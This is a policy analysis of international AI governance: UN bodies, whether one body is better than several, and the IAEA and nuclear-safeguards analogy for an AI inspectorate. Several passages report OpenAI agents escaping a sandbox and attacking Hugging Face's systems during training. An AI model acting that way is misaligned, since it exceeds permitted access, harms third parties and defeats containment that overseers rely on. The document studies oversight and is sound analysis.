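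The UN General Assembly created the Scientific Panel by resolution in August 2025 and, as Euronews (2026) reported, voted on it again in February 2026. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. They write an annual report and shorter briefs on emerging issues, which must be relevant to policy without prescribing it and exclude military AI. The United Nations does not review or approve the findings. This gives the Panel considerable scientific independence, but it has no right to enter a laboratory or obtain a company's records.

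The Panel's work on the Hugging Face breach illustrates the difference. The Panel relied on the two companies' disclosures, wider research, and an investigation by METR, an AI evaluation organisation that OpenAI itself had engaged. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, METR's review would be brief and answer specific questions rather than establish the root cause. The UN's account of the incident therefore depended heavily on what OpenAI chose to disclose and whom it allowed to investigate.

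This dependence is common. In its Preliminary Report of 1 July 2026, the Panel found that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own technology, according to *AI explained*, a summary by the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC). The Panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created along with the Panel, is a forum where governments and others discuss policy. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Stokel-Walker put attendance at more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 other organisations. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reported that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, used the meeting to announce a child-safety pledge, a global fund for AI,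 a network for building countries' AI skills, and an initiative on environmental transparency. None of these involves inspecting frontier developers. OpenAI had seen its models escaping their sandbox more than a month before the meeting but disclosed the breach two weeks after the meeting, and the delegations had no right to be told sooner.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes comes closer to doing a regulator's technical work. The United States promoted the network, whose members cooperate on testing and evaluating frontier models, according to the World Internet Conference. But an institute can demand access to a model only if its own country's law allows it. OpenAI's September plan would have built on this network, which has no Chinese member.

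The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry on the breach, *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (2026), is an AI-generated summary of press coverage, with a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views. Such a monitor can reveal trends in public reports but cannot uncover an incident that a company does not disclose.

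The European Union is a partial exception because it can make binding rules for companies that operate in its member states, but Constantin reported that these rules may not cover the model that OpenAI blamed for the breach. National governments have stronger powers. In June, an order from the US Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. The premise that nobody can inspect or restrict frontier development therefore holds for global bodies but not for states.

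Governments could try to strengthen an existing body. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped secure the Panel and the Dialogue, told Stokel-Walker that the UN can review the two only in 2027 or 2028. He thought a review might give them "more teeth" to begin work on norms and principles, which would still fall far short of inspection. Member states can propose a General Assembly resolution at any time. But governments might trust the Panel's science less if it had enforcement powers and its findings could lead directly to penalties.

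### One body or several

The fullest treatment of this question, *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020), predates ChatGPT and draws on the history of trade, environmental and other international agreements. It defines centralisation as the degree to which a single global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of AI issues. Trade governance, most of which falls under the World Trade Organization (WTO), is more centralised than environmental governance, which is spread across hundreds of separate agreements.

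One main advantage of a central body is that it has more authority over both states and other organisations. The WTO's rules carry such weight that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with them. Environmental governance has no comparable centre, and its agreements have sometimes worked against each other. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, to replace ozone-depleting chemicals. A later amendment resolved the conflict.

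A single body is also more efficient. States pay for one secretariat instead of several, and poorer countries and civil society groups have fewer meetings to attend. Efficiency matters for AI because every separate organisation needs its own machine-learning specialists, who are scarce and expensive.

Cihon and colleagues weigh these gains against the time it takes to build a central institution. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to come into force. More members and higher stakes make agreement slower. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs, while the trade round that began in 1986 took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut among 125 parties. By comparison, The Next Web reported that researchers cited in the Panel's Preliminary Report found that the complexity of the tasks AI can complete was doubling every few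 months. A treaty that named particular tests or compute thresholds could be out of date before it took effect.

A central body can also be brittle. It gives lobbyists a single target, and its rules may be hard to change when the problem changes. Cihon and colleagues cited undue corporate influence at the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic, and the International Labour Organization's difficulty in reforming itself in the 1990s. A flagship AI body could discredit better proposals by failing publicly, or block them by surviving without achieving much, an outcome they called "a fate worse than fragmentation". But they noted that having many forums can also favour powerful companies and states, which can afford to send people to all of them when weaker ones cannot.

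A further problem is that rules strict enough to be effective deter states from joining. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement weakened its legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. The leading AI states may be the least willing to accept strict rules, and a body without those states would not cover most frontier development.

Several bodies would not necessarily do better. When forums compete, states and companies can take a question to whichever suits them. Wealthy states moved intellectual property from one UN organisation to another and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. But campaigners used the same tactic when they left a stalled forum to get a ban on landmines. Cihon and colleagues noticed that leading AI firms had joined an OECD expert group but did not seem to give UN meetings the same priority. Six years later,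 Oweke similarly complained that the companies call for international action but have not shown up in any meaningful way at the UN.

The historical cases show what can happen to an institution, but Cihon and colleagues did not try to measure how often it does. Many of the problems they described depend on how an institution is designed, and they suggested remedies such as rules that expire unless renewed and agreements that members can extend in parts. They also considered AI governance broadly, from self-driving vehicles to labour automation. A body for frontier models alone would be a much smaller undertaking, and they allowed for a narrower scope, writing that an institution could cover only high-risk systems or only large-scale compute.

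Their advice in 2020 was to monitor the existing arrangements and see whether they organised themselves. The results so far are discouraging. According to UNRIC, the Panel counted more than 40 governance frameworks and guidelines and found them fragmented, inconsistent and rarely tested. This is evidence that the existing bodies are doing the job badly, but it does not show that a single body would succeed. Of the four premises, the claim that a single body would be better has the least support. It is most plausible for a narrow task such as verification, where two inspectorates with different methods could reach conflicting findings about the same laboratory.

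### Why the UN's advisers did not recommend an agency

In October 2023, Guterres put the question of a new agency to the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of 39 experts from 33 countries. Its terms of reference allowed for detailed recommendations on an agency's functions, form and timetable. In its final report of September 2024, the body decided not to recommend a new agency.

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI had two main reasons for not recommending an agency with powers of reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement. It concluded after its consultations that the case for one "has not been made thus far", and member states had little appetite for an expensive new organisation. The body also wanted to propose something achievable within a year, and was mindful of the UN's own shortcomings. It therefore recommended lighter measures, including a scientific panel, a regular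 policy dialogue and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. Hickok and colleagues credited the body's report with helping to bring about the Panel and the Dialogue.

The advisers did not rule out an agency for good. They thought one might become necessary if the risks grew more serious and more concentrated, and they listed tasks it could take on. It could set safety standards, monitor systems that might threaten international peace, investigate incidents, verify that states kept their obligations, and coordinate emergency responses. They suggested three developments that might justify starting the process:

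- the prospect of uncontrollable or uncontainable AI systems
- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state
- signs of emerging superintelligence

The events of 2026 partly fit this description. OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed environment, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI treated the incident as a warning about more capable systems. The advisers had required only the "prospect" of systems that people could not contain, and after July it is hard to argue that nobody could foresee them. The evidence on traceability points the other way, because OpenAI identified the agents as its own within days of Hugging Face's report. Tucker and colleagues would presumably consider both tests irrelevant, since they saw a badly supervised company rather than an uncontrollable system. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the advisory body.

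The advisers also warned that waiting for a threat to emerge might make any response too late. That warning is hard to reconcile with their decision to wait, since the cases that Cihon and colleagues collected suggest that a treaty body could take a decade to establish. A government that expected to need an inspectorate in the 2030s would have had reason to begin negotiating in 2024.

After July's breach, Oweke told Stokel-Walker that recent developments had created more political impetus but were unlikely to change much at the UN in the short run. Any larger role for the UN would depend on persuading the US government and its allies to invest in it, which he called "an extremely uphill task".

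## How the IAEA works and how far the comparison holds

Altman has cited the IAEA several times since 2023, usually in a sentence or two. The agency's powers are a poor match for some of what he wanted. It does not license nuclear plants, cannot enter a country without its agreement, and inspects relatively little in the states that have nuclear weapons. But it tracks the nuclear material in most other states, and its inspectors have caught a government lying about plutonium.

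### From Eisenhower's speech to the Statute

The Baruch Plan, an earlier American proposal from 1946, went much further than the IAEA. It would have given an international organisation control of nuclear raw materials and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Their explanations for the plan's failure include Cold War tension, excessive secrecy, and a Soviet belief that it would cement American dominance.

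President Dwight Eisenhower's proposal was more modest. In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, now known as "Atoms for Peace", he suggested that governments give some of their uranium and other fissile material (material that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) to a new agency. The agency would guard it and make it available for medicine, farming and electricity. States agreed on the agency's founding treaty, the Statute, in October 1956, and it came into force in July 1957.

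The IAEA's Statute still contains rules for such a store, including a duty to protect the material from sabotage and "forcible seizure". In practice, states bought nuclear fuel from each other, and the IAEA never became an important supplier. The agency's two lasting tasks are to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses its help for military purposes.

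*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) proposes an International AI Agency with the same double task. The agency would develop safety standards and monitor whether developers followed them, and it would also spread access to frontier AI and its benefits. Promotion gives states without the technology a reason to join, and the IAEA would probably have far fewer members if it lacked that role. But an agency with a legal duty to accelerate a technology would be poorly suited to what OpenAI asked for in June 2026, which was a body that could help to slow frontier development.

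### Who decides, and about what

Each member state has one vote in the General Conference, which meets every year. The Conference approves the budget and elects 22 of the 35 members of the Board of Governors. The other seats go to the states most advanced in nuclear technology, both worldwide and in their regions. The Board decides whether a state has broken its safeguards agreement, usually by simple majority, and no state has a veto. The Director General, Rafael Grossi, heads the staff and answers to the Board.

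The IAEA also writes nuclear safety standards, but under its Statute it can insist on them only in its own operations and in projects it assists. Elsewhere they apply if a state asks. National regulators license reactors, and the IAEA issues no licences. Altman's 2023 proposals therefore drew on two nuclear institutions. The licensing agency he proposed resembled the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and his precedent for a global body was the IAEA.

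Safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounts, inspections and monitoring, are meant to reveal whether a state has diverted nuclear material to weapons. A reactor could pass every safeguards inspection and still be unsafe. Belfield blurs the distinction between safeguards and safety when he describes safeguards as a way to check that nuclear plants are safe. The distinction matters for AI because the feared loss of human control over a model is mainly a safety problem, and the IAEA has the least authority over safety.

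### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under its Statute, the IAEA can inspect only its own projects and activities that the states concerned ask it to inspect. So a state can join the agency and keep most of its nuclear industry closed to inspectors.

Most of the promises the IAEA checks come from a separate agreement, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the five to pursue disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and the IAEA inspects only particular facilities there.

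The treaty also gives states a commercial reason to accept inspection. Its parties may not export nuclear material, or the equipment to process it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards will apply. Belfield proposes a similar "Secure Chips Agreement" for AI, under which a state could import large quantities of the most advanced chips only if his agency had found it compliant. His plan needs both a treaty and an inspectorate, as in the nuclear case, because the inspectorate would have few commitments to check without a treaty.

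The NPT is an awkward model for AI in that its five nuclear-weapon states need not open their weapons programmes to the IAEA, and the inspections they do accept are voluntary. Most of the agency's work is therefore checking that other states have not acquired nuclear weapons. The authority that OpenAI proposed in 2023 would have overseen every project above a threshold, so its first inspections would have been in the states leading in AI. The closest nuclear precedent for inspecting the leading states is probably the arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow, under which each side inspected the other.

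### How safeguards work

Each NPT party without nuclear weapons signs a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, based on a model from the early 1970s. Iran's came into force in May 1974. The checks proceed in four steps:

1. The state declares its nuclear material and the design of each facility that will handle it. Under the original rule, a state normally had to send the design at least 180 days before material arrived. A later rule requires the first details as soon as the state decides to build.
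2. Inspectors confirm that the facility matches its design, then compare the operator's records with what is there. They count and weigh containers, measure the material and send samples to a laboratory.
3. Between visits, cameras watch the places where material could move, and seals show whether anyone has opened a container. The IAEA calls the result "continuity of knowledge". If it is lost, inspectors may have to measure everything again.
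4. The Director General reports the findings to the Board, which decides whether the state has complied.

The agency plans this work around the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material that could be enough for a state to make one nuclear bomb. For plutonium, this is 8 kg. For uranium, it depends on enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The figure is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) and 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium below that level.

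The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% in June 2025. At most about 265 kg of that was uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reported Grossi's earlier warning that the stockpile could be enough for as many as ten bombs. Under IAEA guidelines, inspectors should check such material every month because a state could quickly turn it into a weapon.

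AI has no equivalent of the significant quantity. The physics of a bomb changes little from year to year, but better algorithms let a developer get the same capability from less compute. Altman acknowledged at the 2023 hearing that a compute threshold might have to come down for this reason.

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha and found the declared material in place. During the 1980s Iraq secretly built equipment to enrich uranium, some of it in other buildings at Tuwaitha. The world learned the extent of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave inspectors the right to search almost anywhere in the country.

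The inspectors had counted correctly. The system tested whether Iraq's declaration was correct, but in practice did little to test whether it was complete. Inspectors gained the power to search only after Iraq's military defeat, and they then uncovered the programme and destroyed or removed the parts that mattered.

The IAEA's main remedy was the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement whose model text the Board approved in 1997. A state that adopts it must also report activities such as uranium mining, the manufacture of centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) and related research. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples, which can reveal traces of secret work. But the protocol is voluntary, and the agency can say much less about undeclared activities in a state that refuses it.

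An AI agency that visited only declared data centres would have the same weakness the IAEA had in Iraq. Its reports on those sites might be accurate, but it could miss an important training run at an undeclared one.

### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. But the chemical make-up of samples indicated several operations over several years, so North Korea probably had more plutonium than it admitted.

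In February 1993 the IAEA asked North Korea to let it inspect two sites that appeared to hold nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty. The Board found the country in non-compliance on 1 April and reported it to the Security Council.

A 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's main plutonium facilities under IAEA monitoring and kept the country in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

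Detection worked in this case, with very little physical evidence. The response delayed the programme but did not stop it. Still, more than 13 years passed between the Board's finding and the test, which gave governments several chances to negotiate. An AI agency might not have that much time. If an inspector found that a developer had concealed a dangerous model, the developer could release it or lose control of it the same day.

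### Iran up to 2026

An exiled opposition group, not the IAEA, publicly revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. Inspectors then established that Iran had concealed nuclear work for about 18 years. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in 2006, which then imposed sanctions. Under a 2015 agreement with the United States and five other powers, Iran limited its enrichment and accepted unusually close monitoring. The United States left the agreement in 2018. Iran later expanded its enrichment, and in February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol. Inspectors also lost access to the workshops that made its centrifuges.

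On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, this time for failing to cooperate over nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that day, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June, the United States joined on 22 June, and by the end of the month the IAEA had decided to withdraw its inspectors.

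Until then, the agency had known a great deal about Iran's declared nuclear material. Its inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), which put the total stock of enriched uranium at 9,874.9 kg. A year later, the agency could not give the size, composition or location of the stockpile. Satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of its highly enriched uranium, but not what the vehicles were carrying.

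Inspectors briefly regained some access. In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for new inspections. Grossi told the Board in November that inspectors had since visited almost all the undamaged facilities in Tehran, according to IMNA's *IAEA Confirms Resumption of Nuclear Inspections in Iran*. On 20 November the Board adopted a resolution asking for detailed reports on Iran's stockpile, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void the same day. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and the agency stopped its verification work once more. It has since inspected only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, in June and September.

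Nobody at the IAEA has seen the new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The agency admitted in November that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Iran told the agency that month that it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening further attacks. It also objected to a US reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and said the IAEA must keep what it learns confidential. These are serious concerns for a country that has been bombed twice, but they would also give a government with something to hide a reason to keep inspectors out. The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that no technical obstacle prevented the inspectors from returning. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections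 resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports their complaint that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge for a year and a half.

In June 2026 the Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, for a resolution demanding access, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). On 9 September it voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. Stephanie Liechtenstein of the Associated Press, in *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), considered sanctions unlikely because Russia and China have vetoes. Grossi urged Iran to grant immediate access at a Council meeting in October, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026), but inspectors had not returned to the bombed sites by late November.

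Iran's case shows that the IAEA can measure declared material very precisely while it has access, and that its knowledge quickly goes out of date when access ends. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the known enrichment plants, but also ended monitoring of the uranium they had produced. Some strategists have proposed that states deter each other by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects. A state that attacked a data centre might likewise know less about what its rival had than before.

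### No shared view of the danger

Critics of an "IAEA for AI" argue that governments do not agree on how dangerous AI is, whereas the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945 left little doubt about the danger of nuclear weapons. Belfield accepts that scientists have not reached a consensus, but replies that the leading states already agree that frontier AI could threaten national security. He expects independent tests of new models to settle more of the question.

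Evidence may settle less than he hopes. In 2026 the UN's scientific panel and its critics largely agreed on what OpenAI's agents had done to Hugging Face, but disagreed about whether it was a warning about loss of control or a sign of a badly run company. People could disagree about test results in the same way.

Nuclear history also weakens the objection. The Baruch Plan failed in 1946, when agreement about the danger was clearest. One study in Hatz's review argues that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers became vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in keeping the bomb from other states. On this account, governments could create an AI agency without first agreeing on a theory of AI risk. But the United States and China would each need to conclude that it is safer if both accept limits, which may be harder to achieve.

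### Software rather than material

Another common objection is that inspectors can weigh uranium but not software. Belfield answers that training a model is a physical process, even if the finished model may be intangible. He wrote in 2024 that by 2030 the largest training run could use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's and draw 5 gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce. The supply chain for AI chips is also narrow. Many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on one to three companies, while the sensitive nuclear goods that exporting states control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each.

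This is a good answer before a model exists, as long as frontier training still needs enormous data centres. Belfield acknowledges that his plans would be much less compelling if better algorithms or methods of spreading training across many sites removed that need.

The comparison is less convincing once training has finished. Nuclear accounting works because uranium cannot be copied, so if a container is missing, the records no longer match the stock. Someone can copy a model's weights without removing the original, so nothing is missing. Hatz notes that even advocates of chip controls recognise this difference, and that chips, unlike uranium, emit no radiation for a detector to find. An AI agency could borrow the IAEA's approach to facilities and supplies, but would need another method for finished models.

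Private companies also run nuclear plants, so their role in AI, which Durbin raised at the 2023 hearing, is less of a problem than it may seem. Under a safeguards agreement, the state is responsible for making its operators keep accounts of nuclear material and admit inspectors. An AI treaty could use the same arrangement, although a government might struggle to check a laboratory whose staff understood the technology much better than government officials did.

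### Whether the IAEA failed

Some critics go further and argue that the IAEA is a bad model even for nuclear technology. Belfield, writing before inspectors lost access to Iran's bombed facilities, replies that most assessments consider the agency remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and detecting non-compliance.

The overall record is better than the three cases suggest, because they are the well-known failures. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but in 2026 nine states have them. It is hard to know how much credit the IAEA deserves, since American security guarantees, the cost of a weapons programme and the NPT itself also discouraged states from building the bomb.

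The agency has also failed for different reasons. It missed Iraq's programme because it was looking mainly at declared material, a weakness the Additional Protocol partly fixed. In North Korea it warned governments, but they could not agree on a response that worked. Better inspections would not have solved that problem, or prevented the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The IAEA had reported finding no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme there, and it turned out to be right, but the United States invaded anyway.

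Whether this record would be good enough for AI depends on how much harm a single failure could cause. A system that usually gives warning but sometimes fails can be very valuable when a failure means one more nuclear-armed state. It would be much less reassuring if one failure could cause a global catastrophe.

### How long it took

The IAEA was weak for much of its early life. Belfield points out that its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and that the model agreement for wider inspections came about 13 years after its founding. The Additional Protocol followed a quarter of a century later. Hatz reports the objection, found in several works, that AI develops too fast for an institution that grows this slowly.

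Belfield draws the more hopeful lesson that an AI agency could start small. National safety institutes would first test models together. Governments would then agree on common standards at international summits, begin remote monitoring, and eventually try out inspections of data centres. He concedes that building such institutions could take years or decades.

That is a realistic account of how institutions grow, but it does not answer an objection about speed. Bureaucracy explains only part of the delay. States took less than four years to get from Eisenhower's speech to a working Statute, but they were slower to give the agency power over themselves. Its largest gain in authority came after Iraq exposed the weakness of the old rules. Governments might move faster on AI if they were frightened enough, but a regime that needs failures to expand its powers is poorly suited to risks where the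 first failure may be impossible to recover from.

Belfield's version would also start with a narrower membership. The IAEA's Statute could not come into force until at least three of five named countries had ratified it, and those five included both the United States and the Soviet Union. Belfield thinks an AI agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China. Such an agency could harmonise its members' rules, but it could not give rival blocs inspection reports that both might believe, which is what made the IAEA valuable in the Cold War.

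### What the comparison is good for

Hatz defends the nuclear comparison even though many of the works reviewed conclude that nobody should copy the IAEA directly. Nuclear history offers concepts for thinking about rivalry, such as deterrence. It widens the range of proposals that politicians will take seriously, since governments once discussed giving an international body a monopoly over dangerous nuclear work. It also provides warnings, and the differences between the two technologies can be as useful here as the similarities.

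Hatz's review included only works that set out to learn something about AI from the nuclear case, and excluded those that discussed the comparison without engaging with a nuclear case or theory. Researchers who thought the comparison was pointless would have been unlikely to write a paper that qualified, so the review is not a neutral test of the comparison's value. It is stronger evidence about how scholars use nuclear history than about whether policies based on that history would work.

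Its warnings are still useful for judging particular proposals. One study that Hatz discusses concludes from the Baruch Plan that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. OpenAI's plans of July and September 2026 both put the United States in charge, so Beijing would have much the same reason to reject them as Moscow had in 1946.

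## Mandate: which systems and which tasks

The founders of an AI body would have to decide which AI systems it should cover and what it should do, and neither is obvious. It is fairly clear which materials the IAEA has to check, because a laboratory can tell whether a sample contains uranium. OpenAI's proposals for an AI body have ranged from restricting superintelligence projects to developing technical standards.

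### The possible tasks

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) groups the tasks into four model institutions. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) sorts 49 proposals for new AI bodies into seven models. The two lists largely overlap, and the main differences are that the second splits up the work of setting and enforcing rules and adds emergency response.

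| Task | Ho and colleagues | Maas and Villalobos | Existing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Establish what scientists know | Commission on Frontier AI | Scientific consensus-building | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) |
| Agree on principles | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Political consensus-building and norm-setting | OECD |
| Coordinate national rules | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Coordination of policy and regulation | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) |
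| Check and enforce limits | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Enforcement of standards or restrictions | IAEA |
| Respond to emergencies | No separate model | Stabilization and emergency response | Financial Stability Board, a forum of central banks, finance ministries and regulators |
| Do research together | AI Safety Project | International joint research | CERN |
| Share the benefits | Frontier AI Collaborative | Distribution of benefits and access | Gavi, which funds vaccination in poorer countries |

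The IPCC assesses published research but does none of its own, and governments approve its summary line by line. One recent assessment involved 234 scientists from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers. An AI version would have much less evidence to assess, because there is relatively little research on the risks of advanced AI and companies hold much of the data. Maas and Villalobos also cite the objection that almost two decades of international climate assessments came before the IPCC. The UN's Scientific Panel now does a similar job for AI, so a new regulator would have little reason to duplicate it.

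CERN is a more confusing model because people who call for a "CERN for AI" want very different things. One proposal in the review is for an open research centre whose members share data and knowledge. This is close to the real CERN, whose founding convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results available. The AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues described would have to be more secretive, because its researchers would need access to companies' best models and might copy the weights or learn how to build a similar model. The project could also draw safety researchers away from the companies whose systems most need their attention. A third proposal, which is closer to the Baruch Plan than to CERN, would make an international laboratory the only place in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI.

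### Tasks that conflict

A single body could in principle take on all seven tasks, but some of them conflict, most directly sharing AI and restraining it. Ho and colleagues worried that their Collaborative would spread dual-use technology, which has both peaceful and harmful uses, while helping poorer countries. Yet access gives states a reason to join, as the IAEA's promotion of nuclear energy does. The IAEA has an easier version of this problem because the fuel for most power reactors is not enriched enough for a bomb, whereas a general-purpose model is harder to divide into safe and dangerous parts. A body could let members use a model remotely without giving them the weights, though this would not stop every kind of misuse.

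A regulator that also built frontier models would have to judge its own work and its competitors'. The United States had a similar problem with its Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Graham used as his example at the 2023 hearing, took over regulation.

Emergency response can conflict with enforcement, since a company may be slow to report an accident to an organisation that can punish it. Aviation separates the two. Under ICAO's rules, investigators examine accidents to prevent future ones, not to assign blame or liability.

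Other tasks fit together well. A scientific commission and a safety laboratory need many of the same experts, and Ho and colleagues thought the two could merge. Maas and Villalobos suggested that the body coordinating national rules could also do the monitoring. That seems sensible, because inspectors are often the first to learn that a standard doesn't work in practice.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted that several institutions would share the work of governing AI, and by late 2026 this had partly happened at the UN and among the national safety institutes. But no international body checks whether frontier developers keep to agreed limits. A new organisation would add most by doing this, and it could leave most other tasks to the institutions that already do them.

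### All AI or only frontier models

An inspectorate could not examine every AI system. Billions of people already use AI, and most of its uses have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Some proposals are nonetheless very broad. Rumman Chowdhury, one of Ho's co-authors, separately called for a global body that would oversee all aspects of generative AI and could halt a model's use. Such a body could deal with fraud, discrimination and false information, which affect many people now. But it would need an enormous staff, and its members would have to agree on, for example, what counts as false information. Critics quoted by Maas and Villalobos compared indiscriminate regulation of AI to "regulating the concept of nuclear fission itself".

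A frontier mandate is much more manageable. Belfield expected his agency to concentrate on the five to ten companies able to afford the largest training runs. But the frontier moves. Ho and colleagues observed in 2023 that the frontier models of a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. A model dangerous enough to oversee last year is still dangerous this year unless defences have improved, and more people can now build one like it.

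The regulator's founders would have to choose whether it oversees only the leading developers or every developer whose systems reach a fixed level of danger. Overseeing only the leaders would keep its workload small, but older capabilities would gradually escape oversight. With a fixed level of danger, those capabilities would stay covered, but the regulator would have to watch a growing number of developers. Many proposals do not make this choice explicitly, although it determines whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time.

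### Training, internal use and release

Rules can apply when a developer trains a model, when its own staff use the model, or when it offers the model to the public. Regulating at release is simplest, because the model is finished and the developer wants permission to release it. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during training and internal tests, so a mandate that began at release would not have covered those agents.

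Internal use also matters for recursive self-improvement, since a company could use an unreleased model to build the next one. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much of a company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its compute. A regulator with authority only over releases would have no right to this information.

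Inspecting a company raises the problem of trade secrets. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because it could accelerate other AI developers. That concern is fair on both safety and commercial grounds, but the redactions prevented outside readers from checking much of the reasoning. An international body would have a worse version of this problem, because some of its staff would come from countries that the US government regards as rivals.

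### Military systems

Negotiators could include military AI in the regulator's mandate, prohibit it or leave it out. Maas and Villalobos found one proposal for an authority that would inspect military AI in particular, and another whose main "red line" was the development of weapons without meaningful human control. Existing arrangements tend to leave military AI out. The UN's Scientific Panel cannot cover it, and the EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

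Exempting military systems makes agreement easier because governments are reluctant to reveal what their armed forces can do. Ho and colleagues expected some states to worry that inspections would expose secrets to an adversary, and that they would comply while other states secretly cheated. The exemption gives defence ministries less reason to oppose the treaty, and negotiators don't have to work out how foreign inspectors could visit classified data centres.

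But the military exemption leaves a large gap. The same model can find security flaws for a bank or an army, and the training run looks much the same. A government that wanted to avoid oversight could move a civilian project into its defence ministry. Nuclear safeguards have a similar but smaller gap. The standard agreement lets a state withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for military uses other than explosives, such as submarine fuel. Few states have had reason to do this, but many governments would have reason to use an AI exemption, which could cover some of the most capable models in the world.

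Negotiators could narrow the gap by exempting military uses but not the models themselves. The body would then examine every frontier model that a company trained, and would lose oversight only of copies that the armed forces adapted. This would not cover laboratories that the military ran itself, for which an agreement between armed forces may be more realistic. One proposal in the Maas and Villalobos review is modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for how American and Soviet ships and aircraft behaved near each other. That agreement needed no inspectors, but it did not limit what either navy could build.

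### Compute thresholds

Once the founders have chosen a scope, they need a test that developers can use to determine whether the rules apply. Most existing laws use training compute. Belfield explains that governments would prefer to regulate by capability, but often learn what a model can do only after a developer has trained or even released it. A developer can estimate compute before training, and a small company can be confident that it falls below the threshold.

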